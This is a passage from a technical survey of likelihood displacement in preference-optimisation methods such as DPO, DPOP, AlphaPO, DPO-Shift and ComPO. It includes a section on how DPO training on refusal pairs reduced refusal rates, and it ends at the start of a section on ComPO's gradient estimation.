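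Cho and colleagues make a similar objection. They report that rejected responses still dominate training under DPOP, which can make the model more likely to produce responses unlike those in the training data. They also argue that the penalty becomes substantial only as the probability of the chosen response approaches zero. This is accurate enough for a one-word answer with a small λ, but less so for long responses, whose probabilities are always close to zero. The penalty depends on how far the response's log-probability falls below its value under the reference model, and for a long response that drop can be in the dozens. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a drop of 40 subtracts 4 from u, which is a large penalty.

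### Adding an SFT term

The loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* is

L = L_DPO − (α / |y+|) ln π(y+|x).

The added term is the chosen response's average negative log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant α. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it helps keep the chosen text likely in absolute terms, not just more likely than the rejected text. CPO, first developed for machine translation, also has an SFT term, as do RPO and BoNBoN, two other methods from 2024.

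If m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the weights are

d_w = βσ(−m) + α/|y+| and d_l = βσ(−m).

Unlike DPOP's penalty, the SFT term is always active, and it does not shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Its share of the update therefore grows during training, until the update on a well-ranked pair is mostly ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the values used for the mathematics experiments below, and a chosen response of 100 tokens, d_w/d_l is 1.2 at the start, when m = 0. It rises to 1.8 at m = 2 and 6.6 at m = 4.

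Razin and colleagues proved that, for a single pair and very small steps, the SFT term adds a multiple of ‖g+‖² to the rate at which the chosen log-probability would otherwise change. That amount is never negative, so the term always works against displacement, but it does not reduce the downward push, d_l⟨g+, g−⟩. The same is true of DPOP.

### The results in mathematics and reasoning

Several groups had found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, so mathematics was a natural place to try these methods. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, which wrote 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, ten pairs per problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs, had the new model write new solutions,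 and repeated the process. In each round, the previous round's model served as both the starting point and the reference.

They also used ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives test accuracy in per cent. All the trained models in it used one round of pairs.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
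| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Further rounds raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH. These headline figures combine the effects of the SFT term and repeated training. The term's own effect can be measured after one round, when DPO with the term scored higher than DPO without it by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on MATH.

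Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO does not replace the SFT term in the loss. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses, and lowered it more when the model had first been fine-tuned on those same responses. The earlier fine-tuning makes the chosen responses more likely before DPO begins, but the two weights are still equal during DPO. With the SFT term, chosen log-probabilities rose from either starting point, and accuracy was 73.1% in both cases. The margin grew in all four runs, so it could not be used to tell whether chosen log-probabilities had risen or fallen.

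Supervised fine-tuning alone is not enough either. On GSM8K, it raised the log-probabilities of rejected solutions almost as much as those of chosen ones. The one-step formula predicts this, because when d_l is zero, the rejected log-probability changes by ηd_w⟨g+, g−⟩, which is positive when the gradients point in similar directions.

The GSM8K results fit the explanation that the term improves accuracy by preventing displacement, but the MATH results fit it less well. On MATH, chosen log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO, yet accuracy was no better than before training. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored within a point of the combined loss, so most of the benefit on MATH may come from imitating correct solutions rather than from preventing displacement. The log-probabilities were also measured on training responses, so the test accuracies are better evidence that the method works.

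It is uncertain how far this result carries over to other data. The model had written nearly all the responses itself, so both responses in a pair were reasonably likely from the start. The paper leaves open whether the term is needed for responses from other models, and how the method would perform on instructions that have no single best answer. The gain is not guaranteed even in mathematics, since the SFT term in the mathematics run described earlier raised chosen log-probabilities but made the model worse.

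### Finding the harmful pairs

Filtering requires a way to tell which pairs cause displacement before training on them. Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES score can do this. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, separately for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs each: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and recorded how much the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

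On UltraFeedback, with results averaged over three runs, the subsets ranked in exactly the same order by CHES score and by displacement for every model. Training on the highest-scoring subsets caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring ones made the chosen responses more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the margin towards a fixed target. Because the loss was the same for every subset, this is strong evidence that displacement depends on the choice of pairs and not only on the loss.

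The researchers repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other and adjusts for length. Pal and colleagues had linked this measure to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. In nearly all the subsets selected with these measures, chosen responses gained probability, and the few falls were small.

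The result for edit distance is consistent with Pal and colleagues' controlled experiments. Their pairs differed in very few tokens, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback come from different models and usually differ throughout, so edit distance may be a poor guide to which answers the model treats as similar. If the theory is right, the last embedding fails because it covers only one position, while displacement depends on the embeddings at all positions.

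In this test, Razin and colleagues used the score without length normalisation. They noticed that the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. They did not include length itself among the rival measures. The score may therefore have succeeded partly by picking out pairs with long rejected responses, whose gradients are sums over more tokens and may well be larger.

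### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The second experiment tested whether displacement does harm beyond one-word answers. It used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse many unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and the benchmark's judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise PairRM, a small reward model, decided. Razin and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and held back the rest.

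The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but both refused less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. The log-probability of the chosen responses also fell, and after training the models complied with some prompts for which they had first written two refusals. Together, these results are good evidence of catastrophic displacement.

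The preference pairs explain this result. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of them. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another, much as the one-word experiments taught it to prefer "No" to "Never". The result doesn't depend on using PairRM to break ties, since breaking them at random gave similar results.

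The researchers also trained the models only on pairs with two refusals and, separately, on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. In both cases, chosen responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped. The theory predicts this result for the pairs with two refusals. The result for the pairs without refusals is harder to interpret, because their chosen responses were compliant, so a loss of probability from them does not explain why the model refused less often.

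### Four ways of training on the same prompts

Razin and colleagues then compared plain DPO with three alternatives.

| Training | Data | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | All pairs | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | All pairs | No drop |
| DPO on "gold" responses | Responses by many other models, labelled by people | No drop |
| DPO after CHES filtering | The 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES score | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

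The training was meant to make the models refuse. The SFT term prevented the harm, but filtering the data made the models refuse more often than the SFT term did.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a gradient has only two coordinates, one for refusing and one for wording. The chosen response is a refusal with gradient (3, 1). In the first two rows, the rejected response is a more emphatic refusal with gradient (3.5, 2). In the last row, it is a compliant answer with gradient (−3.5, 2). The SFT term here adds half the chosen gradient to the step.

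| Pair and loss | Step | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals, DPO | (−0.5, −1) | −2.5 |
| Two refusals, DPO with an SFT term | (1, −0.5) | +2.5 |
| Refusal over compliance, DPO | (6.5, −1) | +18.5 |

When both responses are refusals, subtracting one gradient from the other cancels most of what they have in common, which is the refusal that training is meant to teach. The remainder reflects the difference in wording and, in this example, is a small step away from refusing. The SFT term reverses that step, but all the movement towards refusal then comes from the SFT term. When one response refuses and the other complies, the DPO step already points strongly towards refusing and needs no correction.

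The scores of real preference pairs fit this account. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Filtering out high-scoring pairs therefore left mainly those with one refusal and one compliant answer.

Training on the gold responses supports the same conclusion, since it raised the log-probability of the chosen responses with the ordinary DPO loss and no filter. This result is also relevant to the disagreement between the similarity and squeezing accounts. Other models wrote the gold responses, so the rejected ones were probably less likely under the trained model than its own responses would have been. If a low starting probability were the main cause of displacement, training on this dataset should have caused it.

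The judge had already labelled every response, so one could have used those labels to keep only the pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. None of the four runs used this filter, so it is unclear how much the CHES score adds when such labels exist. Its advantage should be greater on data without them, but nobody had yet shown that filtering such data improves a model's answers.

### What filtering costs and where the evidence stops

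The filter removed 95% of the pairs. Razin and colleagues got comparable results when they kept up to 15%, but when they kept more, displacement lowered refusal rates again. This limit was probably so low because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Fewer than 30% of the pairs could therefore have contained one refusal and one compliant answer, and a looser filter would soon have let in the pairs it was supposed to exclude. A dataset with more varied responses might need less filtering.

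Developers who have paid for preference labels will not want to discard most of them, and some discarded pairs may contain useful information. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later challenged dropping difficult pairs and instead trained on the chosen responses from those pairs with an SFT loss. The CHES score also depends on the model, so developers must rank the pairs again for each new model and, in multi-round training, for each round.

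The safety evidence comes from two small models (two and eight billion parameters) and one set of unsafe prompts. Larger models may represent two refusals differently, and other datasets will contain fewer near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always makes models less safe, and leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction-following.

The researchers also aimed only for refusal and made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so a model that declined every request would get a perfect score. Ordinary safety training has to teach a model to refuse some prompts and answer others that look much like them. This experiment could not test whether a filter that keeps one pair in twenty leaves enough data for that.

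## Early 2025: changing the reward function with AlphaPO and DPO-Shift

AlphaPO (January 2025) and DPO-Shift (February 2025) change the formula that turns a response's probability into a reward, while keeping all the training pairs and adding no separate loss term. This changes the weights on the chosen and rejected gradients, which affects whether a training step lowers the chosen response's probability. Yang and colleagues designed DPO-Shift to solve displacement, while Gupta and colleagues designed AlphaPO to adjust the amount of it, because they think a limited amount is useful.

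### Where AlphaPO's reward comes from

DPO's logarithmic reward follows from measuring divergence from the reference model with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice in RLHF. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived the rewards that follow from other measures, an idea that SquaredPO took up again in 2026. Their method, f-DPO, uses f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses. If the derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0, the reward is β f′(u) plus a constant that cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. For one family, the α-divergences, this gives

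r = β (1 − u^(−α)) / α, with α between 0 and 1.

As α approaches 0, the reward becomes DPO's. The other end of the range corresponds to the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model more for assigning low probability to responses the reference model would give.

In f-DPO, replacing DPO's reverse KL divergence with other divergences made the models' text more varied but lowered their accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Accuracy was 67.2% with reverse KL, between 57.4% and 61.7% with three α-divergences, and 54.3% with forward KL. Forward KL produced the most diverse text on most measures.

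Gupta and colleagues took the α-shaped reward, removed the reference model and normalised for length, as SimPO does. With p = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the AlphaPO reward is

r_α = β (1 − p^(−α)) / α.

The loss is −ln σ( r_α(y+) − r_α(y−) − γ ), with the same target margin γ as in SimPO. Without a reference model, the reward no longer follows from a divergence penalty, so α can also be negative or larger than 1. The table gives three special cases with β = 1 and shows how much reward a response gains when p rises by 0.1.

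| α | Reward | p from 0.1 to 0.2 | p from 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (linear) | p − 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0 (SimPO) | ln p | 0.693 | 0.118 |
| 1 (inverse-linear) | 1 − 1/p | 5.000 | 0.139 |

Gupta and colleagues consider it critical to combine this reward with length normalisation, and a worked example suggests why. Suppose a response of 200 tokens has a log-probability 40 below its value under the reference model. With α = 0.25, f-DPO multiplies that response's gradient by e^(0.25 × 40), about 22,000. Length normalisation averages the drop over the tokens, which reduces it to 0.2 and the multiplier to e^(0.25 × 0.2), about 1.05. Without normalisation, even a small α can let a few long responses dominate training.

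### What α does to the two weights

Let c be a response's negative log-probability per token, −ln π(y|x)/|y|, so that p = e^(−c). The reward is then β(1 − e^(αc))/α, and its derivative with respect to ln π(y|x) is β e^(αc)/|y|. The loss multiplies the derivatives for both responses by the same factor, s = σ(γ − r_α(y+) + r_α(y−)). The weights are therefore

d_w = s β e^(α c_w) / |y+| and d_l = s β e^(α c_l) / |y−|,

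where c_w belongs to the chosen response and c_l to the rejected one. Dividing them gives

d_l / d_w = (|y+| / |y−|) · exp( α (c_l − c_w) ).

At α = 0, the ratio depends only on the lengths, as in SimPO. For two responses of equal length with c_w = 1.0 and c_l = 1.4, a pair that the model already ranks correctly, the ratio is e^0.1 = 1.105 with α = 0.25 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905 with α = −0.25. A positive α therefore gives the rejected response more weight than the chosen one, which makes displacement on this pair more likely. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, with c_w = 1.4 and c_l = 1.0, the two ratios swap and a positive α gives the chosen response more weight.

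α also changes s, and therefore the size of the whole step, so the ratio alone is not enough to conclude that a negative α is safer once the model has learned to rank most pairs. The next table uses β = 2.5 and γ = 0.25, the values Gupta and colleagues selected for Mistral-7B, and leaves out the common factor β/|y|. Each cell gives the chosen weight followed by the rejected weight.

| α | Wrongly ranked (c_w = 1.4, c_l = 1.0) | Slight lead (1.0, 1.4) | Clear lead (1.0, 2.0) |
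|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.036 / 0.079 | 0.073 / 0.033 | 0.071 / 0.010 |
| −0.25 | 0.514 / 0.568 | 0.296 / 0.268 | 0.145 / 0.113 |
| 0 | 0.777 / 0.777 | 0.321 / 0.321 | 0.095 / 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 1.181 / 1.068 | 0.321 / 0.354 | 0.042 / 0.053 |
| 2 | 16.4 / 7.4 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A slightly positive α concentrates training on wrongly ranked pairs, where it pushes the chosen response up more than it pushes the rejected one down. On correctly ranked pairs the reverse is true, but both pushes weaken quickly as the chosen response's lead grows. When that lead is clear, α = −0.25 gives a better ratio of upward to downward push than α = 0.25, but still pushes the rejected response down twice as hard. This fits Gupta and colleagues' observation that negative values of α cause more aggressive displacement than positive ones.

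AlphaPO's limit theorem describes the extremes of the table. As α goes to minus infinity, the gradient vanishes for every pair. As α goes to plus infinity, the gradient vanishes for pairs in which the chosen response has the higher log-probability per token, and it grows without bound for nearly all others. Large positive or negative values of α therefore limit training on correctly ranked pairs.

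The training curves show the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with α between −2 and 2 and held the other settings fixed. Displacement was largest for α near zero and smaller towards both ends of the range. Many pairs started out wrongly ranked, and in the first tenth of training the likelihood of chosen responses rose for every α above −2. The table is consistent with an early rise for positive α, but it does not explain the rise at α = −0.25, where the rejected response in a wrongly ranked pair has a larger weight than the chosen one.

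A lemma in the same paper is harder to connect to these curves. It proves that whenever α is at least −|y|, the slope of the reward as a function of the whole response's probability decreases as that probability rises. A given difference in probability then produces a larger difference in reward when both responses are unlikely, which encourages training to lower both probabilities. Since responses usually have many tokens, the condition holds and this incentive remains for practically any α one would use.

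However, the lemma cannot explain why some values of α cause more displacement than others. The slope is proportional to π(y|x) raised to the power −(1 + α/|y|). For a 200-token response, this exponent barely changes, from −0.99 at α = −2 to −1.01 at α = 2. The effects of α come from the per-token probabilities and the step size.

### The scores behind AlphaPO's relative gains

Gupta and colleagues claim that AlphaPO achieves a relative improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 7 to 10% over SimPO and 15 to 50% over DPO. These figures apply to two of the four experiments. In each experiment, an instruction-tuned model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model, PairRM or ArmoRM, ranked them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. Training lasted one epoch.

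| Model and ranker | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO | α | Other settings changed from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PairRM | 22.0% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 0.25 | Learning rate |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 0.25 | γ |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 53.0% | 0.25 | Learning rate |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 67.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 | None |

In absolute terms, AlphaPO beat SimPO by 3.3 points in both PairRM experiments, by 1.4 points on Llama with ArmoRM and by 0.4 on Gemma. The raw win rates had standard deviations of about 1.4 points, so the two smaller gains could easily be noise. On Arena-Hard, AlphaPO scored between 0.2 and 1.8 points higher than SimPO in three experiments and 1.3 points lower on Gemma. The confidence intervals overlapped in all four. On Gemma, plain DPO had a higher Arena-Hard score than both AlphaPO and SimPO.

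The larger gains also depend on how well the SimPO baseline performed. Meng and colleagues had reported a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% for SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 2.4 points above the figure in the table, and AlphaPO leads that result by less than one point. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of the nine methods they compared reached 44.7%, also within a point of AlphaPO. This is only a rough check, because the runs may differ in details such as how the models sampled their answers, but it makes a gain of 3.3 points from the new reward shape look optimistic.

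It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from α. Gupta and colleagues started from SimPO's best settings and adjusted one at a time, often finding improvements within a few tries. On Gemma, the final AlphaPO run differed from the SimPO run only in α, and the gain was the smallest of any model. On the other models, one other setting also changed.

The win rate peaked at a slightly positive α for all three models, 0.1 for Gemma and 0.25 for the other two, and fell on either side, more steeply on the negative side. AlphaPO also remains sensitive to γ, whose best value differed between models. AlphaPO adds α as a fourth setting for developers to tune, along with β, γ and the learning rate.

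On Mistral and Llama, AlphaPO also scored slightly higher than SimPO, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both methods ended up about equally far from the starting model in KL divergence, so AlphaPO's higher scores did not come from staying closer to the starting model.

The best values of α are close to zero, where displacement was largest in the sweep. To minimise displacement, Gupta and colleagues would have had to choose an α near 2 or −2 and accept lower win rates.

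### The case for a moderate amount of displacement

The main evidence that some displacement helps comes from Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a private dataset. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which becomes zero once the chosen response leads the rejected one by a set amount. At regular intervals they measured the log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs. They also had the model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to estimate how likely each answer was to beat one from another model, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

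Win probability was highest at intermediate likelihoods. A curve with a single bend fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line for both model sizes. Models that combined the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood did not perform best, and very large margins often went with worse answers. Answer length does not explain the pattern, since it had no significant correlation with likelihood.

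Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to diversity. When the tokens of the chosen response lose some probability, the model picks other suitable tokens more often, and its answers to different prompts become more varied. They think this helps the model handle prompts unlike those in the training data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another reason why answers can improve while likelihood falls. It found that displacement mainly affects a limited number of tokens, not the model's predictions as a whole.

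Too much displacement does harm, and Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs. Both concern the ten likeliest next tokens:

- With DPO and IPO, the entropy over these tokens, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them, first rises and then starts to fall. By then, tokens from the chosen responses have dropped below their competitors, and the model is becoming too confident in the replacements. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.
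- With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for instance, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

The fall in entropy resembles the growing concentration of probability that Ren and Sutherland observed during DPO and attributed to squeezing. A developer could monitor both quantities and stop training when either begins to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already found similar over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge-loss method, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

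Most of this evidence is correlational, because it comes from runs with different losses, settings and training times, any of which could affect the answers directly. Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of likelihood by adding an SFT term to DPO with several weights. The term had little influence on win probability when it barely changed the chosen likelihood, and the answers sometimes got worse when it raised that likelihood. The scores also depend on a single proprietary reward model, and no human raters checked them.

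The evidence that displacement does harm comes from tasks with less room for variety. Displacement coincided with fewer refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment and with lower accuracy on GSM8K. Shi and colleagues themselves found that models with a higher chosen likelihood gave better answers on two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA. The trend held when GPT-4o graded the answers instead of a word-matching score.

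The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the useful amount of displacement depends on how many good answers a prompt has. A model can improve its average win rate over varied prompts while getting worse on those with only one acceptable kind of answer. Gupta and colleagues compared values of α for AlphaPO by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, and none of their benchmarks measures refusals, so an α that works well for general instructions could still be a poor choice for safety training.

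### DPO-Shift: weakening the push against the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f(λ) between 0 and 1:

L = −ln σ( β ln [ π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x) ] − f(λ) · β ln [ π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x) ] ).

In the simplest version, f(λ) is a constant. In two others, it rises linearly to 1 or falls linearly from 1 during training. Yang and colleagues reason that when two responses are similar, DPO trains the model to make nearly the same text both more and less likely, and that a smaller f(λ) reduces this conflict.

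The rejected weight d_l is f(λ) times the chosen weight d_w. DPO-Shift therefore reduces the downward push on the chosen response, whereas DPOP and the SFT term only oppose it. The table shows the changes after one step, as multiples of the step size times d_w, for the earlier pair whose gradients have norms of 2 and 4 and a cosine of 0.6.

| f(λ) | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
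|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.80 | −11.2 | +10.4 |
| 0.95 | −0.56 | −10.4 | +9.8 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 | −8.0 | +8.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.60 | −3.2 | +4.8 |

As f(λ) decreases, the chosen response does better and the margin grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off for a single step. Compared with DPO, the chosen log-probability gains an amount proportional to

(1 − f(λ)) · ⟨g+, g−⟩,

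and a smoothed version of reward accuracy changes by an amount proportional to

(1 − f(λ)) · ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² ).

The first expression is usually positive and the second usually negative, because the rejected gradient tends to have a large norm. The proof assumes that both losses give a pair the same overall weight. This holds exactly at the start of training, when the model equals its reference, but only approximately afterwards.

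A factor f(λ) just below 1 can have a large effect over a whole run, because DPO-Shift penalises a shared fall in the log-probabilities of both responses, and the penalty grows with the fall. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount D, DPO's loss doesn't change, but in DPO-Shift the expression inside σ drops by βD(1 − f(λ)). With β = 0.1, f(λ) = 0.95 and D = 100, which is plausible for a long response, the drop is 0.5.

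As with DPOP, a model can still offset this penalty by making the rejected response much less likely. In the earlier three-category example, with β = 1 and f(λ) = 0.9, the loss is 0.305 for the intended model and 0.336 for the displaced one, compared with 0.288 for both under DPO. But if the displaced model's probability for the rejected response falls further, from 0.05 to 0.01, its loss drops to 0.090.

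### What DPO-Shift changed in practice

After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. They tried constant factors from 0.5 to 0.99 and six schedules, and measured the results on held-out pairs. Smaller factors gave higher chosen log-probabilities and lower reward accuracy, as the theorem predicts, and even 0.99 produced a visible shift. With 0.9 or 0.95, chosen responses were more likely than after DPO, while reward accuracy stayed almost the same.

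The clearest result is the perplexity of held-out chosen responses, which was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so the average log-probability per token was −2.94 after DPO and −1.50 after DPO-Shift. This is strong evidence that DPO-Shift reduces displacement relative to DPO. Determining whether any displacement remained would require a comparison with the starting model.

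Gradually lowering the factor from 1 to 0.75 balanced reward accuracy and chosen likelihood better than holding it at 0.75. But the factor averaged 0.875 over that schedule, so the improvement may come from using a larger factor rather than from varying it.

The evidence for better answers is weaker. The table gives MT-Bench ratings with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
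|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, constant 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, constant 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, constant 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, constant 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the sixteen settings with MT-Bench ratings, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The best settings led by 0.23 and 0.17 points respectively, which are small margins for the best of sixteen on a benchmark where methods score so close together. On Llama, the rating drops by 0.3 when the factor goes from 0.9 to 0.95, although the theory predicts a gradual change, so much of the variation is probably noise. The low ratings at 0.5 are more informative because they appear on both models. They suggest that weakening the push against rejected responses too much lowers quality, even though chosen responses become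 more likely.

In a separate comparison, a Llama 3.3 70B model judged answers from models trained with DPO and DPO-Shift to questions from UltraFeedback and Capybara. DPO-Shift won consistently when its factor was close to 1. Yang and colleagues also gave the judge a reference answer from the dataset and instructed it to consider which answer was closer in meaning to that reference. They chose this design to measure alignment with the chosen response, and it favors a method that keeps the probability of the dataset's preferred responses high. The result supports their claim about alignment with the chosen response, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer DPO-Shift's answers.

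The DPO-Shift paper compares its method only with DPO, citing the cost of further experiments. Its results therefore don't show whether reducing the weight on the rejected response works better than adding an SFT term or the DPOP penalty.

### Whether one setting can suit every pair

The right balance between the two weights depends on a pair's gradients, but α and a constant f(λ) don't depend on them. When ⟨g+, g−⟩ is positive, DPO-Shift raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one if f(λ) lies between ⟨g+, g−⟩/‖g−‖² and ‖g+‖²/⟨g+, g−⟩. The table gives this range for three pairs.

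| Norm of g+ | Norm of g− | Cosine | Range of f(λ) that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 to 3.3 |

A factor of 0.5 works for the first two pairs, though it has little effect on the second. The third pair needs a factor above 1 because the gradient of its chosen response is so large that an ordinary DPO step also raises the probability of the rejected response. DPO-Shift would raise that probability further.

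Real datasets contain all these cases. Yang and colleagues calculated the two expressions from their theorem for UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama 3-8B before preference training. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the expression for reward accuracy was negative for 81.7%. Since that expression can be positive only if the inner product is, the two figures divide the data into three groups:

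- For about 53% of pairs, a factor below 1 helps the chosen response and slows the growth of the margin. This is the trade-off in the theorem.
- For about 18%, it helps both, although the rejected response also gains probability.
- For about 29%, the gradients do not point in similar directions, so pushing the rejected response down does not lower the chosen one and usually raises it. A factor below 1 weakens that useful push and makes both quantities worse.

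A constant factor can thus improve the average and still be wrong for more than a quarter of the pairs.

AlphaPO's weights vary from pair to pair, but they depend on length and likelihood, not on the overlap between gradients. For the first pair in the table, with responses of equal length, the chosen response gains probability only if d_l/d_w is below 0.83. If its log-probability per token is 0.4 higher than the rejected response's, α must be below −0.46, and if it is 0.4 lower, α must be above 0.46, so no single value meets both conditions. With the commonly selected α of 0.25, the chosen response loses probability in both cases, though it loses less than under SimPO when its log-probability is lower and more when it is higher.

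Gupta and colleagues also derive such a threshold, but their printed formula inverts the gradient ratio, apparently because of a slip between two lines of the proof. They still conclude correctly that wrongly ranked pairs need an α above the threshold and correctly ranked pairs need one below it. A positive α may also suit pairs with a very unlikely rejected response poorly. Such responses tend to have large gradients, so they need a smaller rejected weight, but a positive α gives them a larger one. The shrinking step size limits the damage on these pairs but does not correct the ratio between the chosen and rejected weights.

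Yang and colleagues propose choosing the factor separately for each pair, below 1 where the inner product is positive and above 1 where it is negative. They left this for future work because it would need a lot of extra code. It would also need the gradients of every pair before training begins, and the sign of an inner product can change as the model learns. A wrong factor could do serious damage, since a constant factor of only 1.05 made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text early in training.

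## How the comparison-oracle method ComPO works

AlphaPO and DPO-Shift apply one setting to every pair. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2025) finds an update direction for each pair separately, without differentiating a preference loss on that pair. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into one update.

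Chen and colleagues designed ComPO for low-margin pairs, whose two responses have nearly equal log-probability under the reference model. The log-probabilities differ by at most 3, so neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. Chen and colleagues call these pairs "noisy", though their labels may be correct. They see the DPO loss as only a proxy for what people want from a model. In their view, it works when a pair clearly separates a better response from a worse one, but can cause displacement when the pair doesn't. Razin and colleagues discarded harmful pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues want to keep using low-margin pairs, because a better model should still make y+ more likely and y− less likely.

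A low margin is a crude sign that two answers are similar, since answers with no words in common can have the same log-probability. Chen and colleagues concede that the CHES score probably captures similarity better, but they chose the margin because it is easy to compute.

### The comparison oracle

In optimization, an oracle is a procedure that answers one kind of question about a function. ComPO's oracle compares the current weights θ with changed weights θ′ on one pair:

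C(θ, θ′) = −1 if ln π_θ′(y+|x) > ln π_θ(y+|x) and ln π_θ′(y−|x) < ln π_θ(y−|x), and +1 otherwise.

The oracle returns −1 for a success. In the earlier example with three categories of answers, DPO gave the intended and the displaced model the same loss, but the oracle distinguishes them. Moving from the starting model to the intended one (chosen 0.60, rejected 0.15) is a success, while moving to the displaced one (chosen 0.20, rejected 0.05) is a failure because the chosen response lost probability. The size of the changes does not affect the oracle's output.

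### Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

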